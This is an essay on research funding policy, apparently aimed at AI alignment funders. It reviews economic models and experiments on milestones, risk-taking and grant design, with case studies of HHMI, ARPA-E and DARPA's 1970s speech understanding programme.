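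A public funder seems unlikely to cancel grants by lottery, but Green and Taylor point out that real grant rules are often vague about what happens to late projects, which has a similar effect. In a later model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, where projects can suffer setbacks, the best policy after a late setback is again to choose at random between cancelling and extending. A sponsor who cannot commit to this gives the contractor more time.

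In Green and Taylor's model, everyone knows from the start that the project is worth finishing. The deadlines exist only to stop the researcher from diverting money, and a sponsor who trusted the researcher completely would keep paying until the work was done. The model therefore supports milestones for a team that might drift away from its hard goal, but not for a team that is certain to keep working on a goal known to be reachable.

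### The value of stopping hopeless work

For most hard goals, nobody knows whether the chosen approach can succeed. Moroni studies projects of this kind, where the people involved become more confident when they reach a milestone and less confident as time passes without progress. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes the same use of milestones in venture capital. Investors fund a prototype first to learn something about the project's quality at a reduced cost, and they can stop if the results are bad.

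The saving can be large, but it depends on how well the milestone predicts success. Suppose a funder has ten proposals that each take five years, and two would work. Funding all ten to the end takes 50 years of work, or 25 per success. Now suppose the funder reviews each project after one year.

| Review after the first year | Projects that continue | Total years funded | Years per success |
|---|---|---|---|
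| No review | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Stops three-quarters of the hopeless projects and none of the good ones | 4 | 26 | 13 |
| Stops three-quarters of the hopeless projects and half of the good ones | 3 | 22 | 22 |
| Stops half of each kind | 5 | 30 | 30 |

An accurate review nearly halves the cost of a success, but one that also rejects half of the good projects saves very little. If the result is unrelated to the hard goal, the review is worse than no review, even though the funder spends less in total and may feel disciplined.

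A demonstrable goal can easily be a review of the last kind. Whether a team delivers a working tool on time is evidence of its competence, but perhaps not of whether its approach to the hard goal is sound. A funder who wants to stop hopeless work needs a milestone that a doomed approach would probably miss, and that milestone usually has to come from the hard part of the agenda.

The value of stopping a project also depends on what else the money could fund. The table assumes that money saved on one project can pay for another that is about as good, but if only a few groups in the world work on a problem, the funder may have nowhere better to send it. Green and Taylor note that in models where the parties learn about a project's value over time, a common result is that a funder who can't fully control the researcher may end the project too early.

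### Why rewarding visible output makes scientists cautious

Rewarding whatever discoveries appear, without setting milestones, also leads to safe projects in Gross and Bergstrom's model of hidden effort and risk. In that model, the scientific community sets the rewards by deciding how much prestige, funding and job security a given result should bring.

In their example, a scientist chooses an effort level e and a risk level r, both between 0 and 1. The project gives a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and a publishable result is worth r on average. Riskier projects therefore fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. The expected value is e × r × (1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at e = 1 and r = 0.5.

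If the community could see effort, even without seeing risk, it could pay every hard-working scientist the same, whatever the result. Scientists would then have no reason to avoid risk, and the community would get the full 0.25. If effort is hidden too, equal pay gives scientists no reason to work, so those who publish have to earn more than those who don't, which penalizes scientists whose projects fail, including those who took bold risks.

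In this example, the community could bring output back to 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries far more than modest ones. But scientists dislike having their livelihoods depend on luck, and because they set the rewards themselves, they choose a flatter scale. Both effort and risk then fall, and output drops to about 0.203, almost a fifth below what was possible. Gross and Bergstrom prove that risk falls below its most productive level when effort affects only the chance of publication. For the more realistic case, in which effort also makes a published result better, they give a numerical example and an intuition but no general proof.

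On this view, a funding programme that calls for risky research but asks applicants what their last grant produced is sending a mixed message, though an understandable one, because past output is the only evidence of work it can check. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers also list pressure for quick results and the wide use of publication statistics among the causes of caution. O'Connor (2017), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, explores the possibility that caution spreads without anyone choosing it, because the way research groups form, grow and dissolve works against risky science.

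A hedged agenda seems to help only partly with this problem. Gross and Bergstrom consider only a single project, but they acknowledge that real researchers can combine risky work with safer bets. A team that delivers its demonstrable goal has shown that it isn't idle, so a funder might be more willing to forgive a failure on the hard goal. But the demonstration doesn't show that the team worked on the hard goal, so a team that neglected it could still blame bad luck.

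Watching the work directly would be better evidence. Gross and Bergstrom exclude very large projects, such as those in particle physics, because people in the field can see who is working. A funder might get some of the same benefit with a small team by visiting its laboratory often and reading about its failed attempts. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, Bergstrom favours "more funding of people".

Bolder research may not produce more. Gross and Bergstrom's model assumes that the best output requires some risk. Curry, in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, calls this a long-standing and widely held assumption and says he is not sure it is true. The case for bold alignment research doesn't require the assumption to hold in general. If the hard goal is necessary and every known route to it is risky, cautious researchers will miss it, whatever effect caution has on average output elsewhere.

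### Whether to attempt the hardest part first

A team with both goals in its plan also has to decide where to begin. The best-known advice on this is Teller's (2016) *Tackle the Monkey First*. Teller, who runs X, a company that pursues very ambitious technology projects, asks the reader to imagine teaching a monkey to recite Shakespeare while it stands on a pedestal. A sensible team would spend no time on the pedestal until it knew that the monkey could learn. Teller thinks some people will build the pedestal first anyway, so that they have something to show when the boss asks for an update.

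Suppose a project has two necessary parts and the team gets one attempt at each. Each part takes a year, and the easy one succeeds with probability 0.9 and the hard one with probability 0.2. A team that starts with the easy part spends an average of 1.9 years, because nine times in ten it goes on to spend a second year on the hard part. A team that starts with the hard part spends an average of 1.2 years, because four times in five it stops before starting the easy part. The chance of completing both is 18 per cent in either order, so the expected time per success is 10.6 years when the easy part comes first and 6.7 years when the hard part does.

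Early work on the easy part can also make a project harder to stop later. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, argues in her newsletter (2022) that every dollar spent on the pedestal adds "friction to quitting" once the team discovers it can't train the monkey.

The right order also depends on how long each part takes. With one attempt at each, the team should start with the part that has the higher chance of failure per year of work. In the example, this is 0.8 for the hard part and 0.1 for the easy one. If the hard part took ten years instead of one, its figure would fall to 0.08 and the team should start with the easy part, for an expected time of 10 years rather than 10.2. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on research practice, a half-hour task with a 90 per cent chance of success should come before a four-hour task with a 40 per cent chance. If the longer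 task took only two hours, it should come first.

This matters for alignment because attempts at its hard problems seldom fail by a predictable date, and advice to start with the hardest part is of little use if work on that part never ends. The essay recommends looking for information before trying to complete anything. The researcher runs a quick check on each part, such as searching for a counterexample or testing a small sample of data, and carries out the full plan only if the parts pass. X's *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* describes a similar procedure. Investigators get a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to understand an idea's biggest risks, and many dozens of ideas are dropped at that stage. Some interpretability researchers likewise limit open-ended exploration to two weeks.

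Keeping funding is a strong reason to start with the easy part only if an early demonstration gives the team a lasting reputation. Suppose the chance of renewal is 0.8 after a demonstration and 0.3 without one, as in the previous section, and the hard part takes two years, with a review at the end of each year. Solving the hard part also counts as a demonstration. If a demonstration helps only at the next review, the team has a 4.3 per cent chance of completing both parts in either order, and starting with the hard part takes fewer years of work per success. Starting with the easy part improves the team's chances at the first review, but the team must then pass another after a year of hard work with nothing to report. If the demonstration instead keeps the chance of renewal at 0.8 for every later review, starting with the easy part raises the chance of completing both to 11.5 per cent. It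 then takes about 20 years of work per success, compared with 31 when starting with the hard part.

The more important exception is when finishing the easy part helps with the hard one. In the earlier case where each part takes a year, this might raise the hard part's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4. Starting with the easy part would still take 1.9 years on average, but the project would succeed 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of the time, so each success would take an average of 5.3 years of work. Starting with the hard part would still take 6.7 years per success. Starting with the easy part is better as long as it raises the hard part's chance above about 0.32.

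This is the stepping-stone claim expressed in numbers, and it is easy to abuse. A team that prefers the easy part can always say that it will help later, and no one can measure the hard part's chance of success before or after the easy part is done. A funder can ask which obstacle in the hard part the easy result would remove, and whether a quicker experiment would show that it does. A tool for finding faults in neural networks might pass this test if the hard work has stalled because nobody can check a proposed explanation. If the work has stalled because nobody has an explanation to propose, even an excellent tool could leave the hard part's chance of success at 0.2.

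## Laboratory experiments and comparisons of grant schemes

Manso's model predicts that people will avoid an untried method if an early failure can cost them pay or funding. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments, where they can assign pay schemes at random but the task takes only about an hour. They have also compared real research grants, which were not awarded at random. None of these studies paired a demonstrable goal with a hard one, so they provide evidence only about the deadlines, measures and tolerance for failure that a hedged agenda relies on.

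### Paying people to explore

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), 379 people across several versions of the experiment each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, the participant chose a location, price, colour, and sugar and lemon content from more than six million combinations, then saw that period's profit and one customer reaction. A letter from the previous manager recommended the business district and gave a good recipe for it, but the manager had never tried selling anywhere else. The best location was the school, where customers wanted sweet, cheap, pink lemonade instead of the sour, expensive, green lemonade that suited the business district. Moving there raised profit only if the participant also made large changes to at least two other choices, so participants who explored usually had some bad periods first.

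The groups differed only in their pay schemes. One group received a fixed 50 francs per period (100 francs were worth a dollar). Another received half of all its profits, and a third received half of its profits from the last ten periods only. This third scheme follows Manso's model because it rewards later success without penalizing early failure. Two further groups had the third scheme plus a milestone. The experiment ended if their profits over the first ten periods came to less than 800 francs, and one of these two groups would then receive 250 francs as compensation.

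| Pay scheme | Participants | Choices away from the recommended location, first ten periods | Ended at the best location | Best profit in a single period (average, francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 128 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 117 |
| Half of later profits | 47 | 82% | 80% | 145 |
| Half of later profits, with milestone | 71 | 47% | 45% | 126 |
| Half of later profits, with milestone and compensation | 78 | 59% | 65% | 134 |

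The last two columns leave out the 13 people in the fourth group and the 21 in the fifth who missed the milestone. Adding the milestone removed nearly all of the extra exploration. Compensation seems to have restored some of it, but this result is less certain because the difference is not statistically significant when Ederer and Manso compare where everyone was selling after ten periods, including the people about to leave.

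Participants could pass this milestone without exploring. It required an average of 80 francs per period, and the group paid for all its profits averaged 96 even though it explored little. Ederer and Manso acknowledge that their prediction depends on this choice of threshold. A milestone that people could reach only by leaving the business district would presumably have encouraged exploration. The experiment is therefore a warning only about milestones that a team can pass without working on the hard goal.

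In this experiment, participants paid only for later profits worked even during the ten early periods for which they earned nothing, contrary to what a funder might fear. They spent 31 seconds on each decision, compared with 24 for those on the fixed wage, and already took longer during the unpaid periods. They also kept better records: 82 per cent carefully tracked their choices and profits, against 55 per cent on the fixed wage. These results complicate the multitask model's case for flat salaries. A fixed wage left people free to explore, but many of them searched carelessly, and they tended to record either everything or nothing.

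Ederer and Manso also considered whether participants had simply read the pay scheme as a hint. They showed another 70 people two schemes, payment for all profits and payment for later profits, and had them roll a die to decide which one they would get. Of those paid for later profits, 69 per cent ended at the school, against 39 per cent of those paid for all profits.

Tolerance for failure can also be a mistake. In a second experiment, 30 people could prospect for gold on a mountain that paid out half the time, try an unknown mountain that paid out either always or never, or stay at home. Under the tolerant scheme, only gold from the second of two periods counted towards their pay, while under the ordinary scheme both periods counted. When the unknown mountain had a 35 per cent chance of being rich, 24 people tried it first under the tolerant scheme and 9 under the ordinary one. The employer's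 expected profit was slightly higher under the tolerant scheme, at 91 against 87. When the chance was 5 per cent, 17 people stayed at home in the first period of the tolerant scheme, and the employer's expected profit was 59, compared with 76 under the ordinary scheme. A funder who wants to copy the tolerant scheme needs some idea of the odds, which is hard to get for a goal that nobody knows how to reach.

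Participants were randomly assigned, so the pay schemes clearly caused these differences, but how far the differences carry over to research is much less certain. In the lemonade game, a better location existed, participants learned their exact profit after every attempt, and a bad period cost them well under a dollar. An alignment researcher may have to choose the next experiment without knowing whether the last one succeeded. The lemonade result also needs repeating. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) registered an attempt with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, which was still running in March 2026.

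Another experimental argument for milestones has recently weakened. People put work off, and in a 2002 study Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found that they performed better with evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. Hyndman and Bisin repeated the study in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2025) and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect. Milestones may still be useful for stopping hopeless work or preventing the diversion of funds, but a funder should not count on them to make researchers more diligent.

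### Taking the measure for the goal

Profit was both the measure and the goal of the lemonade stand, so nobody could confuse the two. In most organisations the measure only stands for the goal, and managers can lose sight of the difference and act as though the measure were the goal. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might track satisfaction with a survey. A manager who begs customers for high marks knows that this is gaming the survey, but one who has surrogated thinks a higher score is better service.

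In two experiments reported in *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy tended to substitute the measure for the strategy. The tendency was weaker when pay depended on several measures of the same strategy. One plausible reason is that several measures sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

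Surrogation is goal displacement within one person's thinking, and it could be one reason alignment researchers misjudge how much of their work serves the hard goal. Asking them how they divide their effort would not reveal the problem.

The remedy that Choi and colleagues tested would be easy to copy. A funder could judge a team on an honesty test, an experiment with a deliberately faulty model and an outside expert's opinion, instead of on one score. But all the measures would have to represent the hard goal. Three measures of whether a fault-finding tool works would only assess the tool. Even if using several measures keeps people from mistaking a measure for the goal, all of them could still be wrong about stronger models.

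It is also uncertain how readily scientists surrogate. A researcher who has spent years on a problem may be less likely to mistake a measure for the goal it stands for than someone who has just learned a company's strategy.

### Long grants and short ones

The closest example of a hedged agenda in this literature is an anecdote. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work, but thought the third, a method for targeting particular genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it instead and had strong evidence that it worked within four years. The review of his grant renewal began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice" (Azoulay, Graff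 Zivin and Manso 2011, *Incentives and Creativity*). He later shared a Nobel Prize.

The two safe projects helped Capecchi get funding, but he worked on the risky one. This arrangement gave him very little protection. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong data in time. We are also much less likely to hear about scientists who took the same risk and failed.

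Azoulay and colleagues asked whether scientists take more such gambles when the funder allows for failure. They compared the NIH's standard grant with the investigator programme of the non-profit Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). An NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project with defined deliverables, and is hard to renew after a failure. HHMI usually appoints a scientist for five years, renews most appointments at least once, and lets the scientist change direction. A scientist who loses the appointment still gets two years of funding to find other support. At renewal HHMI asks for only five papers, although the median investigator publishes 25 in the first five years, so publishing more brings little reward.

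In practice, HHMI was lenient at first and stricter later. About 15 per cent of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28 per cent of those who remained lost it at the second. A stronger publication record improved the chance of renewal only at the second review. This pattern is close to the scheme that worked best in the lemonade-stand experiment.

HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so a comparison with average NIH grantees would be worthless. Azoulay and colleagues began with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small enough that the winners still needed grants from elsewhere, mostly from the NIH. The comparison then took several steps:

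- They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from gender, degree, career stage, type of laboratory, earlier NIH funding and highly cited papers as head of a laboratory.
- They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. This left 69 and 348.
- They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. Someone with an even chance of appointment counted nine times as much as someone with a one-in-ten chance.
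- They compared how each group's output changed from before appointment to after it, which removes any fixed difference in ability.

By this method, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent. The number of papers among the most-cited 5 per cent rose by 55 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 97 per cent. HHMI investigators also wrote on newer topics, judging by the age of their papers' keywords, and a wider range of journals cited them. Their keywords from before and after appointment overlapped about 10 per cent less than those of the prize winners.

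The HHMI investigators also had more failures. Compared with the prize winners, they published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking, which would be hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked future stars. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the investigators published 39 per cent more papers overall, so their rate of failure may not have risen at all, although the two figures come from somewhat different calculations. Higher output does not explain their gain in top papers in the same way, because the share of their papers reaching the top 1 per cent rose by roughly two-fifths.

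The two groups' output moved together for three years after appointment, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. This delay matters for setting milestones, because an evaluation at the end of a typical three-year grant would have found no benefit.

Some of the difference may still come from selection. The weighting adjusts only for what Azoulay and colleagues could observe, and HHMI's panel may have recognised scientists who were about to try something new anyway. The two groups did have similar trends in output before appointment and similar variety in their topics, and universities nominated the scientists, who could not apply themselves. But no statistical adjustment can rule out that an expert panel saw something in a candidate that was missing from the publication record.

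Even if the appointment caused the whole effect, it is unclear which part of the appointment caused it. HHMI gave its investigators larger budgets, detailed feedback and prestige as well as time and freedom. They did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They may have attracted better students, since each trained an average of 1.13 future winners of early-career prizes, compared with 0.23 for the comparison group. When HHMI investigators applied to the NIH, they received worse scores than the prize winners in the comparison group. That could mean NIH panels dislike exploratory work, or that people with secure funding write less careful applications.

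All of these scientists had already shown what they could do. HHMI's panel looked for a high-impact paper that the candidate had produced without a former mentor, and such papers strongly predicted who got an appointment. HHMI therefore requires a demonstration first and gives freedom afterwards, over the course of a career instead of within one grant. This is the case described earlier, in which a demonstration earns a lasting reputation. The study gives much less support for offering the same freedom to people without such a record, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how far the programme could expand.

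Their measure of success also depends on other biologists recognising good work and citing it within about a decade. In alignment, citation counts could reward methods that later fail.

### Milestones at ARPA-E

Researchers at ARPA-E, the energy research agency that the US Congress modelled on DARPA, have much less freedom than HHMI investigators. Their projects usually run for two or three years, and the agency's programme directors set technical milestones and check progress every quarter. By law, the directors must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives the best account of how they do this, drawing on Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's analysis of the agency's internal records from its first six years.

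Each quarter, a director rated every project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a major one and might not recover. Over all quarters, 55 per cent of ratings were green, 38 per cent yellow and 7 per cent red. Of the red projects, 34 per cent had a better rating in the next quarter. All but three of the projects that ARPA-E ended early were red when they stopped.

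Directors added or deleted at least one milestone in 45 per cent of projects, and probably in more, because the database did not record every revision. A director might lower, postpone or drop a target that a team had missed because it was too ambitious, or make later targets harder for a team that had met its earlier ones easily. Unlike the fixed threshold at the lemonade stand, these adjustable milestones give a team some room to fail, provided that it can explain the failure to someone who understands the work.

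Changing milestones also makes the ratings difficult to interpret. A project can go from red to green because the research recovered or because its milestones changed, and ARPA-E did not systematically record why milestones changed. The National Academies also had no control group, so their figures describe how ARPA-E manages projects but do not show whether that management improved the research.

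In a later paper, *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) report that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to start risky projects, can make public research funding more productive.

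That would follow if the managers had correctly identified the weaker projects. But the cut itself can also do the damage, for instance by taking away the year in which a team had planned to write up its results. To tell these explanations apart and learn how many good projects the reviews stopped, an agency would have to keep funding some of the projects its managers wanted to cut, preferably chosen at random.

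ARPA-E takes its risks mainly at the start, when its directors choose projects without having to follow outside reviewers' scores. According to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, about half of the projects funded between 2009 and 2015 would have missed a cut-off based on average scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, find that directors favour proposals that reviewers disagree about or describe as creative, with no significant loss in short-term performance. This is encouraging for funders of unusual ideas, but there are not yet long-term results to show that the risk is justified.

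The directors who choose projects serve three-year terms, and 70 per cent of projects had at least one change of director. The National Academies found no sign that this made a project more likely to end early or finish badly. This is weak evidence that a funder can keep its promises, although teams may have been cautious from the start because they expected a change.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one young agency and a small group of researchers. Goldstein and Kearney consulted for the committee that produced the National Academies' assessment, and they co-wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* with two of the committee's members, Pierre Azoulay and Erica Fuchs.

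### Problems that suit the ARPA model

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that this style of management suits only programmes with a clear mission that managers can break down into quantifiable goals, with some way to track progress towards each. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E started a programme on storing electricity for the grid and required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The agency wanted storage cheap enough to change the industry, so the target closely matched its real aim, and companies later adopted the figure as a benchmark.

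They doubt that the ARPA model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH effort to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. The same objection would apply to a programme to understand how neural networks reach their outputs or to give AI systems reliable values, but not to a programme to build a tool that finds one known kind of fault. On this view, an ARPA-style agency is well suited to the demonstrable goal in a hedged agenda but poorly suited to the hard one.

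The technology should also be at an early stage, when it exists but is little explored and has plenty of room for improvement. Many techniques for testing and monitoring current models probably meet this condition, but the hard goal does not as long as nobody has a method to improve. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues add that public money does most good where private firms cannot easily bring an idea to market. In energy, for example, a new technology needs a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers straight away. For alignment, this would favour demonstrations that AI companies have little commercial reason to fund.

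The HHMI study seems to count against giving managers so much control. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues reply that in an ARPA agency the manager mainly does the exploring. The manager picks a neglected problem, backs several competing approaches and can accept that some will fail, so each team may have a narrow task while the programme remains exploratory. This is plausible, but the HHMI study can't test it, because the NIH grants in the comparison had no such manager. The arrangement also depends heavily on one person's judgment. A manager who cannot tell whether the hard goal has come any closer will have to redirect the teams using some other measure, most likely progress on the demonstrable goal.

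Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues propose that existing agencies vary the length of projects, the frequency of reviews, the level of funding and the terms of their managers. An agency that funds alignment could likewise require some teams, but not others, to pair a demonstrable goal with the hard one. Some years later, outside experts who did not know which teams had this requirement could compare the teams' work on the hard goal. Such a trial would test the pairing directly, though its result would be only as good as the experts' ability to recognise progress.

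## Speech recognition and chess as measurable targets for the study of intelligence

AI has no such trial to learn from, but several programmes gave its researchers a measurable target, and what followed is well documented. One of the earliest was DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976. Its founders hoped for machines that could understand ordinary speech, which nobody knew how to build, but they agreed on a specification that a laboratory might meet in five years. No agency set chess as a target, but researchers pursued it for decades, partly because anyone could follow the score.

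### The 1971 specification

Lawrence Roberts, the head of DARPA's computing office, started the speech programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He later recalled its chairman, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, saying that nobody could make a computer understand human speech. According to the National Research Council, Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words from any speaker. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records Bill Woods of Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), one of the contractors, recalling that the request also included noisy input, real-time response and a three-year deadline.

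Roberts's advisers, who included Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, told him that this was out of reach but that a smaller target might be possible in five years. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reproduce the proposed target in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. A system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone. It could restrict speakers to a 1,000-word vocabulary, a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task. It had to misinterpret fewer than 10 per cent of sentences and use no more than about 300 million instructions per second of speech. The advisers gave this "a moderate chance of success" by 1976. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five.

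Restricting the grammar and the task had a scientific rationale. Early in the programme, people tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. They were wrong about a quarter of the time, even when they could name several possibilities for each sound. When they could also look up which words fitted and consider what the sentence might mean, they identified 96 per cent of the words. The sound alone did not contain enough information, so a machine would also need information about grammar and meaning. A narrow task made it feasible to supply this, but it also allowed a system to pass with much less understanding than ordinary conversation requires.

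### Harpy and Hearsay-II

Five large groups worked on the programme, and Carnegie Mellon University had the best results. Reddy estimates in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that his group there had between a million and 100 million possible designs. They built a series of "throw-away" systems, using each to learn about part of the problem, instead of perfecting one design. They ended with two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, that used knowledge of language in very different ways.

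Harpy did much of its computation before anyone spoke. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. A small example grammar in Erman and colleagues' account allows six sentences, including "please help us" and "please show me everything". The compiler then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the full task of 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

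When someone spoke, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and searched for the path through its network that matched them best. For each segment, it extended every surviving path by a step, updated the scores and dropped any path that scored too far below the best one. More paths survived when the speech was unclear, so a few badly heard sounds seldom eliminated the right sentence. The search was fast because it typically compared only 3 per cent of the nodes with the sound. However, Harpy could only return sentences that were already in its network.

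Hearsay-II kept different kinds of knowledge in separate programs, called knowledge sources. One classified sounds, another proposed words, and others checked grammar or predicted what might come next. They communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard, where each could post a hypothesis with a credibility rating. A new hypothesis could trigger other knowledge sources, and a scheduler decided which of them to run first. The system worked outwards from short word sequences it had identified fairly confidently. In one example, the speaker asks, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Before settling on this, the system considers several other openings, including "Are you" and "Are Reddy cited by".

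The results from September 1976 were:

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | not fixed | "many" | not fixed | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| System Development Corporation | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

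The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence. Hearsay-II has two figures because the group ran it with two grammars.

Only Harpy clearly met the specification, and it used about a tenth of the permitted computing. Hearsay-II's error rate of 9 per cent was also below the limit, but it came from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third would have put it over. Reddy reports 16 per cent with the simpler grammar, from about 100 sentences of training data.

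Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, give three main reasons why Harpy was more accurate, and only the first concerns its basic design. Harpy searched efficiently enough to keep doubtful paths for longer. It also had better rules for how words run together, which Hearsay-II could have used as well. Finally, its builders had tuned it much more thoroughly, because they had settled its structure earlier and tests on it took few resources. The Hearsay-II group assembled its final configuration in August 1976, a month before the deadline. The scores therefore partly reflected how early each group had stopped changing its design.

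Hearsay-II influenced AI more widely than Harpy did. By 1980 researchers had applied its structure to combining data from several sensors, working out the structure of proteins, analysing images and modelling how people read. Newell studied Harpy as a possible model of human speech understanding, and another researcher adapted it for images. But Harpy's network grew very large as the language became more complex. Reddy acknowledges that its methods did not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, although he thought better use of computer storage would solve this. Roberts had first wanted 10,000 words, so Harpy, which did best on the reduced target, was not an obvious route to the original one.

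Carnegie Mellon did not put most of its effort into Harpy, so this is not a clear case of a demonstrable goal favouring the wrong method, though it looks like one. Reddy describes Hearsay-II as the speech group's major research effort of the previous three years, and he lists four main contributors to it and two to Harpy. Harpy's role resembles that of the small demonstration in the earlier illustration, which satisfies the funder and leaves most of the researcher's time for harder work. This may not have been a deliberate hedge, though. Reddy says that the group pursued several approaches because they all looked promising, and both systems aimed to meet the same specification.

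### The origins of the statistical approach

The programme also supported an early version of the methods that later dominated speech recognition. James and Janet Baker were graduate students at Rockefeller University, which had neither speech experts nor enough computing power for their work. They moved to Carnegie Mellon, where James Baker built a system called Dragon and demonstrated it in April 1974. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats recorded sound as evidence about a sequence of words and speech sounds that the machine cannot observe directly. The model assigns probabilities to the steps in that sequence, and the system looks for the most probable whole sequence.

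Most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon were trying to give machines explicit knowledge of language. A later account quoted by the National Research Council describes Baker's system, Dragon, as having "no intelligence. Nothing but numbers". Yet it made mistakes in fewer sentences than the group's previous system, Hearsay-I (51 per cent compared with 69 per cent across a range of tasks), but ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy's builders kept Dragon's single network and its practice of delaying decisions, but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

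The Bakers went on to IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released a general dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The speech programme deserves only part of the credit. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had worked out the theory of hidden Markov models, and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM independently developed statistical models of language. The programme contributed colleagues, computers and a shared measure of accuracy. The measure may have mattered most, because the original Dragon system was a poor theory of language by the surrounding laboratory's standards and would have been easier to dismiss without error rates.

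How much the specification distorted research therefore depends on what the hard goal was. If the goal was to build machines that recognise speech, the error rate helped by drawing attention to a promising method that most experts disliked. But it also favoured systems that did not address how a machine could understand language, which was a distortion if that was the goal. William Meisel, an industry analyst, later complained that the programme's most successful system had virtually no linguistic capabilities.

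### A target met and a programme cancelled

Reddy calls the programme one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. DARPA still ended it without funding the second five years.

One reason was that people disagreed about whether the programme had met its target. The specification set a limit on errors but left much of the test undefined. BBN's grammar allowed an average of 196 words at each point and Harpy's allowed 33, so BBN's system had a much harder task. In an experiment with Hearsay-II on 34 sentences, the error rate ranged from about 6 to 21 per cent depending on the vocabulary and grammar. Researchers had no agreed way to correct for such differences. According to the National Research Council, some researchers and some of DARPA's own managers concluded that the programme had failed.

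A clearer result might not have saved the project. In November 1975, ten months before the final tests, a DARPA official, Major Carlstrom, told a meeting of speech researchers that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He expected DARPA to have difficulty maintaining it at the same level. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but hadn't produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". A machine that answered questions about documents in an artificial grammar was evidence of scientific progress, but the armed forces could not use it. Roberts, who had planned the second five years, had left DARPA by then. This is the commitment problem in Manso's model, except that the researchers had arguably succeeded.

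The target may still have helped to secure the first $15 million. Roberts was overruling an expert committee, and a specification with a date was easier to defend than an open-ended study of speech. But DARPA had given AI laboratories a lot of money in the 1960s with few specific objectives, so he might have found the money without a specific target. The evidence that the specification helped to start the programme is much stronger than the evidence that it protected the work afterwards.

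In 1985 the computer scientist Mark Stefik warned of "the dangers of prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones" on an underdeveloped field. The history of speech recognition only partly supports him. The field was advanced enough for one system to meet the target, and the target did not prevent the work on Hearsay-II. But in 1976 there was no agreement on what success meant or what should follow from it. A funder could have settled both questions in 1971 by specifying the test and what researchers would receive for passing it.

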